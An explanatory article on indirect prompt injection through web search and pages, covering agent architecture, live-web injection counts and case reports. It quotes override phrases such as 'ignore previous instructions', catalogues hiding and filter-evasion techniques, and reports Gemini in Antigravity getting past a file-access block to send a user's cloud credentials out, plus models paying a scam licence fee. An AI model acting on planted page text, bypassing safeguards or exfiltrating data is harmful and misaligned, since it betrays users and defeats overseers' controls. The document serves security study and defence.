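# Prompt injection through search results: how AI agents come to act on advertised services and planted instructions

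## What it means for a web page to instruct an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses and uses a tool, such as a search engine, a page reader or a payment service, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. People use agents to compare prices, fill in forms and write software. Much of what an agent reads comes from web pages written by strangers, and some of those pages contain text meant for the agent, such as a recommendation to use a service or a request for the user's details. The agent may act on this text as if the user had typed it.

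Security researchers call the general problem prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone, usually the user, talks a model into producing material its developer forbids. When a web page carries a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

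### One search, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for dental insurance quotes. The agent has her name, date of birth, sex, postcode and dental history from earlier conversations and a stored profile. Its developer has given it separate tools for searching, reading pages and sending requests to web addresses. The search then runs as follows.

1. The developer's instructions and the list of tools open the context, the single stream of text that the model reads at each step. The user's request comes after them.
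2. The model writes a query, "dental insurance quotes", and the software around the model passes it to a search engine.
3. The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts from pages. The software adds them to the context. One extract describes a quote service.
4. The model requests that page, and the software adds the page's text to the context as well. The text includes a line for AI assistants: they should submit the customer's full details to the service's endpoint, meaning a web address to which software sends requests, often with data attached.
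5. The model reads the whole stream again and writes its next tool call. It might open another insurer's page. It might also send the user's details to the endpoint.

Text written by a stranger enters the agent's context at step 3, before the agent has opened any page, and stays there alongside the user's request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that before each step, software turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Short role markers show where the developer's text, the user's text and a tool's output begin. Nothing else in the model's design separates them, and the model processes all three with the same computation.

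Developers train models to give weight to these markers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions from several sources. OpenAI ranks system messages above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes tool output as material to be "incorporated, but never obeyed".

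Models learn that rule imperfectly. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then tested them on text whose style didn't match its marker, such as text in a user's style inside a tool result. The classifiers mostly reported the role that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, success rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have another cause, but a further test also suggests that the confusion helps attacks succeed. In one type of attack, rewording the planted text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument cut success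 from 61% to 10%. A role marker is therefore only part of the evidence a model uses to identify a text's role, and whoever writes the page controls much of the rest.

### Indirect prompt injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued instead that once an application fetches text from outside, an attacker can reach other people's systems without direct access by leaving instructions where the application is likely to find them. They named this indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it, classifying delivery methods and harms. Willison credits them with the term.

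Search was among the delivery methods from the start. An attacker could put the text on a public page and use search engine optimisation to raise the page's ranking so that more agents would read it. Greshake and colleagues also found that text invisible to human readers worked on the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which read the page the user had open. Attackers often did not need to spell out each step, because a model given only a goal could work out the actions. The harms Greshake and colleagues list include data theft, fraud, slanted summaries and undisclosed advertising. The demonstrations used GPT-4 and other systems of early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often it works on current models.

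Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. Hofer and colleagues specify that the attacker controls neither the user's message nor the developer's instructions, and depends on the agent to fetch the planted text during normal work. The definition is hard to apply because whether a sentence on a web page counts as an injection depends partly on what the user asked for, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

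### Commands, offers and false claims

The bluntest form is a command to the agent to drop its instructions, placed where people will not see it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the recruiter's software to approve it. Because such a command has nothing to do with the agent's task, an agent or a filter can sometimes recognise it. OpenAI's security staff consider it the early form of the attack. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), adding direct instructions to a Wikipedia article could once be enough for an attack to succeed, but models have since become less vulnerable.

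An open offer of a service, by contrast, describes something useful and explains how an assistant should use it. On the dental quote page, for example, the text is visible to anyone, bears on the user's request, and does not ask the agent to abandon anything. The quote service is an advertised service because web content offers it to the agent. It is also a discovered service because the agent first learned of it during the task, and neither the user nor the developer chose it beforehand. A shop that puts up such a page may be honest, but a thief can use the same wording. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this in November 2025 with a page posing as a programming guide. The page offered coding agents a tool for visualising the user's code, and the tool's supposed requirements included the user's cloud credentials. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recounts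 the case. The offer was in type one pixel high, so text worded as an offer can also be hidden from people.

The third form is a false claim that makes a harmful action look like part of the job. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers built to test ChatGPT. Amid routine text about a company restructuring, the email says that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit a name and address to an outside system for checking. No one had given that authorisation, which a careful agent would want to verify. The email succeeded in half of the trials when the user had asked for thorough research on that day's messages about new employees.

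OpenAI's staff conclude that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. They base this on attacks against their own products, which may differ from those elsewhere. Such attacks are hard to filter because software can search for phrases typical of a hidden command, but to catch a false claim it must recognize that the claim is false, often without the background knowledge needed to do so. Checking for false claims may also miss an open offer, which can be entirely truthful.

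### Why agents cannot ignore every instruction on the web

Developers cannot prevent prompt injection by forbidding agents to follow any instructions from the web, because following such instructions is a large part of what makes agents useful.

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions from a web page. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to connect her shop to a delivery company. The agent finds the documentation for the company's API, the interface through which one program uses another. It contains instructions to send each order to a certain address, or endpoint, with the customer's name in one field and a secret key in another. Every line is an instruction from a third party, and many involve sending data to an endpoint, but the agent could not do the job without acting on them. The same is true of software installation guides and the steps on an airline's check-in page. Greshake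 and colleagues also note that one way to give a model a tool is to tell it in words how the tool works.

Harmful instructions can take this form too. Willison's other collection, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, includes a hypothetical software package whose notes tell the reader to run a helper program before the tests. The helper steals data, but nothing in the instruction reveals this, and thousands of honest packages have similar notes. Willison doubts that an automated check on the agent's commands could reliably stop the theft. PromptArmor's page also relied on agents following such instructions, and it posed as the kind of guide a coding agent searches for.

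The rule also misses some attacks. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to make a coding agent run harmful code by arranging the files it would download and unpack. A reader of his report observed that the agent had never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack.

A more workable distinction is between instructions about means and instructions about ends. The delivery company's documentation explains how to do what the programmer asked, and she had chosen the company. The dental page explains how to get a price from one particular service, but following it also determines two things the user had left open, which company receives her data and how much of it. An agent deciding whether to act has to compare the proposed action with what the user wanted, and the grammar of the page is little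 help with that comparison.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, but an action is authorised only if it is covered by what the user or developer asked for or agreed to. The dental agent can send any text it holds to any address on the internet, but the user has not agreed to most of the messages it could send.

When instructions on a web page lead an agent to misuse its own permissions, the agent is what computer security has long called a confused deputy. The attacker lacks permission to do something, so he tricks a program that has it into doing it for him. Similarly, a caller might persuade an office assistant with a key to the records room to read out a file. The lock works as intended and the assistant commits no burglary, but the caller gets the information through her access.

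In ordinary programs, engineers can usually fix the fault. The standard fix for SQL injection is to send the database the command and the user's text separately, so that the text can never run as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far and has no built-in line between data and instructions, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this principle, once the dental agent had read the quote page, it would have no more access to the user's dental history than the page's owner has.

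The fault can lie in the agent's permissions as well as in the deception. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats prompt injection and "excessive agency" as separate risks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), matches prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks and excessive agency with unauthorised action. The dental agent shows both problems, because the page contains a misleading request and the developer gave the agent a tool that can send anything anywhere.

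A user's authorisation is rarely as clear as a permission setting, because people give agents incomplete instructions. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects, and these two demands conflict. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users against telling an agent to review their emails and take "whatever action is needed", because such a broad request makes it easier for a stranger's hidden text to pass for part of the task. Checking each action separately is also not enough. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that a combination of actions can cause harm even when each is authorised. For example, an agent may have permission to read a medical record and to contact insurers, though the user never agreed that it should send the record to an insurer.

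### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a list of the capabilities that turn a planted instruction into a data theft. He warns against combining these three:

- access to private data, such as files, emails or a stored profile;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

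In security, exfiltration means sending private data to a party that should not have it. An agent can do this without an email tool, because a web address can contain data and a site's owner can log every address that visitors request. If an agent opens a page or loads an image whose address contains the user's postcode, the site's owner receives the postcode. Willison therefore counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible means of exfiltration, along with links that the agent only displays for the user to click.

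Each capability is common and useful, and the danger comes from combining them in one session. A user can do this without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. A supplier that secures its own product still cannot control what else the user connects to the agent.

The dental agent has all three capabilities, and its task makes them hard to avoid. Comparing advertised prices requires no personal data, but getting a personal quote requires private facts, access to insurers' web pages and a way to send those facts to an insurer. Willison advises removing at least one capability, which here would mean giving up part of the task or handing it back to the user.

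Willison's list covers data theft but not other harms. An agent with a payment tool can follow a planted instruction and lose the user's money without reading any private file. The list describes what an attacker could achieve, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Willison has reported that newer models are much harder to trick, but he does not accept a run of failed attacks as proof of safety.

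### Which steps the user authorised

The user asked for dental insurance quotes. She did not name a company or mention her personal details.

| Step | Authorised? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "dental insurance quotes" | Yes | She asked for quotes, and a general search reveals nothing about her |
| Open the pages in the results | Yes | Reading them is an obvious means to what she asked for |
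| Tell her that the quote service exists and which details it wants | Yes | This is the information that she sent the agent to find |
| Send the service an age band and a region for a rough price | Unclear | Quotes depend on some facts about the customer, but she chose neither the facts nor the recipient |
| Send her name, date of birth, sex, postcode and dental history to the endpoint | No | Only the page called for this, and she had not chosen the service |
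| Pay a fee or accept a policy | No | She asked for prices |

The dental user's request may well imply that some insurer will eventually receive some of her details, because insurers price policies on personal facts. It does not settle which insurer or which details. The service's fields for name, date of birth and history reflect what the company wants to collect, which may be more than it needs to set a price. A defender of the agent could argue that the fifth step still follows from her request, since a human broker would fill in the forms without calling the client about each box. But the client chose the broker and handed over her details for that purpose. The dental user told her agent about her teeth in other conversations, for other reasons, and she has never heard of this company.

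These answers are the same whether or not the service is honest. Even if it is a real broker with good prices, she did not authorise the fifth step, although it may do her no harm. If she had picked the service herself and agreed to send it those five details, the same line would have been ordinary documentation, and the agent would have been right to follow it.

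## What has been found on live websites

Researchers have found planted instructions on the public web, but only a few. Most try to disrupt AI systems or keep them away, and very few ask for private data. The largest count is by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as the one behind a shop's website). They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet.

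### How the researchers counted

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for specific phrases, because running a language model or another trained detector over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns, which gave them 3,963 phrases. They found 31,206 matches.

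Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and inspected them to check whether each text worked as an instruction to an AI system or only described one. They accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real injections.

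Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common the practice is, because the Censys and Shodan results came from searches for pages containing the phrases. The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent opening pages at random would rarely encounter one, but agents do not browse at random. Rates were low among the 10,000 most popular sites in general, but job listings and shopping sites, where people do send agents, had elevated rates even in some of the higher popularity bands.

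Site operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18% came from people who post material on someone else's platform, such as job adverts, and about 2% came from user comments. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. The typical injection was therefore added on purpose by the site's owner rather than by an intruder.

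The wording of the injections was repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues removed details that varied, such as numbers and subjects, and sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

### What the text asked for

The reviewers labelled each injection by its apparent purpose. Some injections received more than one label, so the counts below overlap. The counts also include the Censys and Shodan results and do not represent shares of the whole web.

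| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text or reuse these personal details |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
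| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite a page or favour a job candidate |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Site owners use many of these texts defensively, to object to companies that copy their work or to catch automated job applications and forum posts. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but it is often hard to tell whether the motive is offensive or defensive. One text in their collection contains a request for random numbers, followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

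Some defensive text also contains instructions for an agent to contact an outside address. The researchers found 598 injections on 18 hosts that worked as honeypots, which are traps that make a bot reveal itself. One injection instructed the agent to request a certain page and include its model's name and the answer to a sum. Like the text on the invented dental insurance page, it directed the agent to send data to an endpoint. The honeypot's author wants to detect bots and asks for nothing about the user, but an agent that complied would still have sent data to a recipient its user had never chosen.

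Among the promotional texts, two templates come closest to advertising a service. The first, found on 540 pages, described its page as the authoritative source on its subject, with instructions for AI systems to trust no other source and a request for prominent citation. The second, which appeared 1,262 times on 359 pages, was an instruction for the AI system to send the user to a particular domain instead and then stop. Each template came from a single host, so the page counts reflect the size of two websites rather than a widespread practice. Neither template includes a request for the user's details. But if an agent looking for dental quotes obeyed one of them, the user would get one company's claims or address instead of the comparison she requested, and might take it for the agent's own judgement.

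### How the text stays out of sight

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Just over half of all the injections were in HTTP headers. Others were in comments in the page's code, in descriptions written for search engines, or in the data that messaging apps use to preview a link.

The remaining 4,608 injections were in parts of the page that a browser can display. Khodayari and colleagues opened these pages in January 2026. They classed 2,703 injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. Site owners most often hid text by giving it nearly the same colour as the background, covering it with another element, placing it off-screen or shrinking the type.

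The researchers put the overall hidden share at 87%, which may be slightly high. They counted text as hidden when its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Text just under that limit is faint, but most people can read it.

These tricks work because many agents do not see a page as a person does. A common kind of page reader extracts the text from the page's code and discards the styling, including any that hid text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test in which Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in plain view. The text extractors dropped the instructions in a code comment and an image description. They kept the other four as ordinary page text, including one styled not to display and one in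 white on white. One of the six instructions told the assistant to say that a £52 subscription was free. This was one person's test on one page, but it shows how a hidden instruction can end up beside the real prices with nothing to show that it was hidden.

An instruction hidden from people may not reach an agent either. A tool that passes on only a page's text leaves out the headers, which were the most common hiding place in the large count.

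Other methods are meant to get past security filters. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques in all. Attackers split a sentence across several page elements, insert invisible characters between letters, or replace Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A filter that searches for a fixed phrase then misses the instruction, but a language model may still interpret it correctly. Some pages use a script to assemble the instruction after loading, so it reaches only agents that run the page's scripts as a browser would.

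### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 distinct injections from their collection on 13 models. They gave each model the pages containing the injections in four formats, making 5,200 trials, and asked it to summarise the page each time. The researchers read each answer and found that the model had followed the planted text instead in 81 trials (1.6%).

The models followed the injection far more often when they received the page as plain text, with its code stripped out. They did so in 3.9% of trials with plain text, compared with 1.1% for either the HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The rate was 0.2% for the server's raw response, including headers. The smallest models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. The researchers attribute the difference to clues that an instruction was hidden from people, which are present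 in code and snapshots but not in plain text.

Errors explain part of the difference, because a model that produces no usable answer cannot obey an injection. HTML code and raw responses were too long for some models' context, and about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw-response trials ended in errors. Snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of trials, so the low rate of obeyed injections for snapshots is better evidence that structure helps. The plain-text rate may understate how often models obey instructions they have read, because stripping a page to its text also removes any instruction placed in a header.

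The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the smallest models. In six trials, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway. In one of these, the model warned about the page but still switched to German as the page instructed.

The trials did not test agents with tools. Writing nonsense in a summary does not leak anyone's data, and a model that ignores a request to write nonsense might still fill in a form if a page gives it a plausible reason. Khodayari and colleagues note that other tasks could produce higher or lower rates.

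### What three security companies found

Three companies reported on prompt injection on live websites in spring 2026. Unit 42 published its report in March. In April, *AI threats in the wild* described a scan that Brunner, Liu and Pande carried out for Google. The same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an analysis by its researcher Sewani. Unit 42 and Forcepoint drew on telemetry, the data from their monitoring systems.

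| Report | Material | How it selected cases | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl editions of 2 to 3 billion pages | Common injection phrases, then sorting by Google's Gemini model, then human review | Types of injection and a relative rise, without totals |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Detections in that telemetry | Percentages by aim and method without a total, and 13 described cases |
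| Sewani | Live sites in Forcepoint's telemetry | Four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM" | Ten pages |

Google's results resemble those of the large count. Google's staff found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to drive agents away, including one page that lured them to a second page that never finishes loading. They found only a few texts aimed at stealing data, and these were crude. Most of the harmful texts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and there was little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

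Google's most quoted figure is a 32% relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Without totals, the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl editions also vary in size, and Google does not report correcting for that. The figure suggests that malicious cases are increasing, but it is weak evidence of how fast.

Unit 42 found more cases involving money. One site's code described a paid plan and included instructions for an agent to take the user to the subscription page and start a login. Other sites had instructions urging agents to donate through a payment link, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Overall, though, the most common aim in Unit 42's figures was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

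Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of its injections were in plain view, a far higher share than Khodayari and colleagues found. The two figures are hard to compare because half of Khodayari and colleagues' larger collection consists of headers, which are invisible by definition. Unit 42 looked for malicious pages in its own telemetry, which may also cover a different part of the web from a public archive. The gap is at least a reason not to assume that planted instructions are always hidden.

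The PayPal page is also one of Sewani's ten cases, so the two reports' counts cannot be added together. Sewani treats the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs that the author meant the page to work. Neither company reports that an agent made the payment. Another of the ten cases used invisible text to send users to a particular website, a technique Sewani calls one of the most widely deployed. The large count is weak evidence for that claim, because its redirect template came from a single host.

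### Signs of organised crime

Several sites share templates, and Sewani infers from this that someone is using "organized tooling". But neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Khodayari and colleagues also saw heavy reuse of wording but say their data does not show coordination.

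Reuse can have ordinary causes, such as people copying a well-known phrase or a single setting spreading across many servers. In the large count, a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts and a template demanding endless repetition of a fixed string on 1,018, almost always once per host. Such close numbers suggest that both came from one piece of software or one operator, although the researchers do not identify a source.

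Individual pages give better evidence of criminal intent. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 shows a page with 24 injection attempts, and whoever wrote it had evidently worked through a list of hiding methods, which are labelled as numbered layers in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a working ad-review system. There are also signs of automation. Google found a promotional text that seemed to come from a search-marketing tool, and SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler linked ten code repositories behind such sites to one actor, with code comments typical of AI-generated programs. These cases show that some fraudsters build and reuse pages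 aimed at agents, but not how many people do so or whether anyone sells the tools.

### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the AI system's existing task, and they conclude that people who plant text rarely use subtle persuasion. But the 99% figure partly reflects the search method. Many of the 3,963 phrases they searched for were versions of "ignore previous instructions", so the search was likely to find text containing such a command and to miss text without one.

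A search for known attack phrases would probably miss the line on the dental insurance page, because it contains no override command. It would probably also miss a polite recommendation to use a paid service. The template that declared its page authoritative did open with an override command, and the researchers might never have found it without that command.

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call their result a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections. The same limitation affects several of their other findings:

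- The 13 attempts to extract secrets show that crude commands seldom ask for them. They do not show how often web pages ask agents for users' details in ordinary language.
- The compliance rates come from the same collection, so they mainly measure whether models obey blunt commands, the early form of the attack by OpenAI's account. Researchers who write their own planted text can test subtler wording.
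- Khodayari and colleagues suggest that filters look for override wording and hidden text first. An open offer has neither.

Google's method has the same weakness, even though it uses a language model. Google gave Gemini only the pages that had already matched a phrase, so Gemini could not find pages that the phrase search had missed. Some of Google's phrases address AI systems directly. These would catch an offer beginning "if you are an AI", but not one worded as ordinary advice to customers and their assistants. Sewani's four phrases are even narrower.

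Two of Unit 42's cases suggest that some attackers seek the same ends without telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. One was a visible footer on a site impersonating a betting company. It presented the site as official and the only trusted source, and Unit 42's description mentions no command to ignore earlier instructions. The other was the subscription instructions described above, which were part of a product description, as advertising often is. Two cases cannot show how common such text is.

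*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) extends the search to GitHub, where programmers share code, and examines who writes hidden text for AI systems there and why. It includes projects that use hidden text to direct their own agents. Because the study concerns hidden text, it would not include an offer in plain view on a project's front page.

A model that judged the meaning of every page could find more, but it would be expensive to run at this scale, and planted text could mislead it. It would still miss most pages behind a login, because Common Crawl largely excludes them, and any instructions that a dishonest site shows only to AI agents.

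Whether an offer counts as an injection depends partly on the user's request, so instead of counting injections, researchers could count every page that invites AI agents to send personal details to an endpoint. That count would include honest booking services and ordinary technical documentation. It would measure how often agents encounter such requests, but not how many of the requests are dishonest or how many agents comply.

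## Reported cases of pages offering agents a service

A scan can find planted text on web pages, but it can't show what an agent with tools does after reading it. Three case reports describe the resulting payment or request. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, describes a fake documentation page that charged agents for a software licence. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from November 2025, details the programming guide, mentioned earlier, that offered coding agents a tool. Pluto Security reported in 2026 that a page could make an agent contact an address its user had never given.

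Zscaler found its page on the live web. PromptArmor and Pluto Security wrote their own planted text to demonstrate an attack.

| | Zscaler | PromptArmor | Pluto Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | Help with a coding problem | Help connecting an application to an Oracle product | To have one page inspected |
| What the page offered | A $3 licence as the fix for an error | A tool for visualising the user's code | No service, only another address to open |
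| What the agent did | Paid, when running on 4 of 26 models | Sent code and cloud credentials to the "tool" | Opened the second address in 8 of 8 trials |
| Step nobody had authorised | The payment | Reading the credentials and sending them out | Contacting an address that the page chose |
| Confirmed victims | None | None (demonstration) | None (demonstration) |

### A $3 licence for a fake software package

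The page that Zscaler found posed as documentation for a fake Python package. Its author had filled the page's code with terms that programmers search for when an installation fails, to make it rank higher in search results. An agent could so reach the page by searching for the package or for help with an error.

According to the page, the error would go away once the developer bought a licence key for $3. Buyers could pay by card through the payment company Stripe or transfer about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a transfer, a script on the page made up a key and displayed it.

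The offer appeared in three places on the page. People who opened it in a browser saw the payment options, and a block of text positioned off-screen repeated the offer for agents. The page also listed the licence as a product, with a price and a payment link, in JSON-LD, a format websites use to describe themselves to search engines. Zscaler suggests that agents may give such structured data more weight than ordinary text, but adds that this varies between agents, and its test did not isolate the effect. Repeating the offer also makes it more likely to reach the model, since the tool that reads the page for an agent may keep only parts of it.

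To test whether agents would pay, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real money. Zscaler instructed the agent to help developers with coding problems by reading documentation and giving guidance, and to decide for itself which tools to use. It set no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

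Four of the 26 models paid, or about 15%, but that share is not an attack success rate. Zscaler does not report how many times it tried each model, so a model that paid once in many attempts would count the same as one that paid every time. Both Llama models date from 2024, so their failure is weak evidence about newer systems.

The agent had a payment tool and was free to choose its tools, but that alone did not give it permission to pay. The instructions that Zscaler published mention guidance but not purchases. Some users may agree in advance to small purchases. The $3 payment would then be authorised, but the user would still be defrauded, so an agent also needs some way to judge whether a seller is honest.

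Amit Banker, a director of security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspects the scammer kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But the page was also aimed at human developers, who might pay $3 without much thought, so the price could have been set for them. Related sites charged similarly small sums to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The code repositories linked to these sites had names that referred to restaurant bookings and visa applications, tasks that people might well give to an agent.

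The scammer's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the site's price, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. This suggests that nobody had paid the site's price in cryptocurrency when Zscaler checked. Card payments do not appear in a public ledger, so it is unknown whether anyone paid by card.

### A site impersonating DeBank

The second site Zscaler found had an address imitating that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site advertised itself through hidden text near the bottom of the page. This text contained instructions for AI systems to ignore earlier instructions, rank the site first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?", and avoid the word "Auction", which was part of the fake address. It also gave false reasons to trust the site, including a user score of 9.9 out of 10, and the page's metadata listed the real DeBank site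 as the page's publisher.

For this site Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the 26 models to identify which addresses were trusted for DeBank. The verdicts depended on what else the models could read:

- When the models also had the genuine DeBank site, none accepted the fake.
- When they had the fake site and other web sources but not the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake.
- When they had only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

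Zscaler concludes that models judge better when they have a known genuine site for comparison. This is plausible, because a model with both addresses can see that they differ. But the evidence is weak because only one model failed in each of the other two conditions, and a single failure could be due to chance. Zscaler's overall figure of two failures in 26 combines results from different conditions. The task was also easier than ordinary browsing because the models knew they were supposed to judge which addresses to trust, while an agent in the middle of another job might not check.

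A genuine site also helps only when the user has a particular service in mind. The user in the invented dental insurance example didn't name a company, so her agent would have no known address to compare with the one it found.

### A code tool offered to Google's Antigravity

PromptArmor's demonstration used Antigravity, a code editor from Google in which an agent running on the company's Gemini model reads and changes the user's code. The user wanted to connect an application to a new Oracle product and gave the agent the address of a guide she had found online. The agent did not find the page by searching, but the tool on the page was still a discovered service because neither the user nor Google had chosen it.

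*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) includes a condensed version of an offer hidden halfway down a guide. According to the page, the tool needed a summary of the user's code, a few excerpts and the user's credentials for Amazon's cloud service to visualise the code. It would supposedly use the credentials to upload the finished picture to cloud storage, and an honest tool might ask for storage access for the same purpose.

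The attack then ran as follows:

1. Gemini read the guide and treated the tool as a way to help the user understand the integration.
2. It collected excerpts of the code and tried to open the file that held the user's credentials. Antigravity blocked this, because its default settings keep the agent out of files that the user has excluded from shared code.
3. Gemini displayed the file's contents with a terminal command instead, which the block did not prevent.
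4. It wrote the code and credentials into a web address and instructed a browser subagent, a helper agent that operates a web browser, to open that address.
5. Antigravity restricts its browser to a list of permitted sites, but the default list included webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. The code and credentials appeared in the log there.

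At the third step, according to PromptArmor, Gemini worked around the block on its own. Willison quotes the model's written reasoning that two file-reading tools had failed and a terminal command might succeed. As in Greshake and colleagues' early demonstrations, the model worked out some of the steps itself, here including how to get past a safeguard. It is easier to say here than in the licence case that the agent exceeded its authority, because the user had asked for help with an integration and a setting specifically barred the agent from the credentials file.

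The attack depended on some of the user's settings. Antigravity's browser tools had to be on, although PromptArmor reports finding three other ways to leak data without them. The user had also accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when a plan or command needed her review. She could have watched the agent and stopped it, but Antigravity's interface encourages people to run several agents at once and check on them later. PromptArmor describes one successful attack and gives no success rate.

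### Google's response and later findings

PromptArmor skipped the usual step of reporting the flaw privately before publishing it, because Google had already indicated that it knew about the risk of data exfiltration, and Antigravity showed new users a warning about it. Google's bug-reporting page listed data exfiltration through prompt injection of the browser agent among its "known issues". According to Willison, this meant that Google was working on a fix but would not pay rewards for new reports. Another researcher, who had found that Antigravity could leak data through images, wrote that Google had classed his report as intended behaviour. The two responses are hard to reconcile, unless Google changed its position or regarded the leaks as different problems.

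Johann Rehberger published *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* on Embrace The Red the same day as Willison's post. It traces several of Antigravity's weaknesses to Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. In Antigravity, he extracted secrets through the tool that reads web pages and through images displayed in the chat. Removing webhook.site from the browser's list would probably not have stopped either leak, because neither used the browser subagent.

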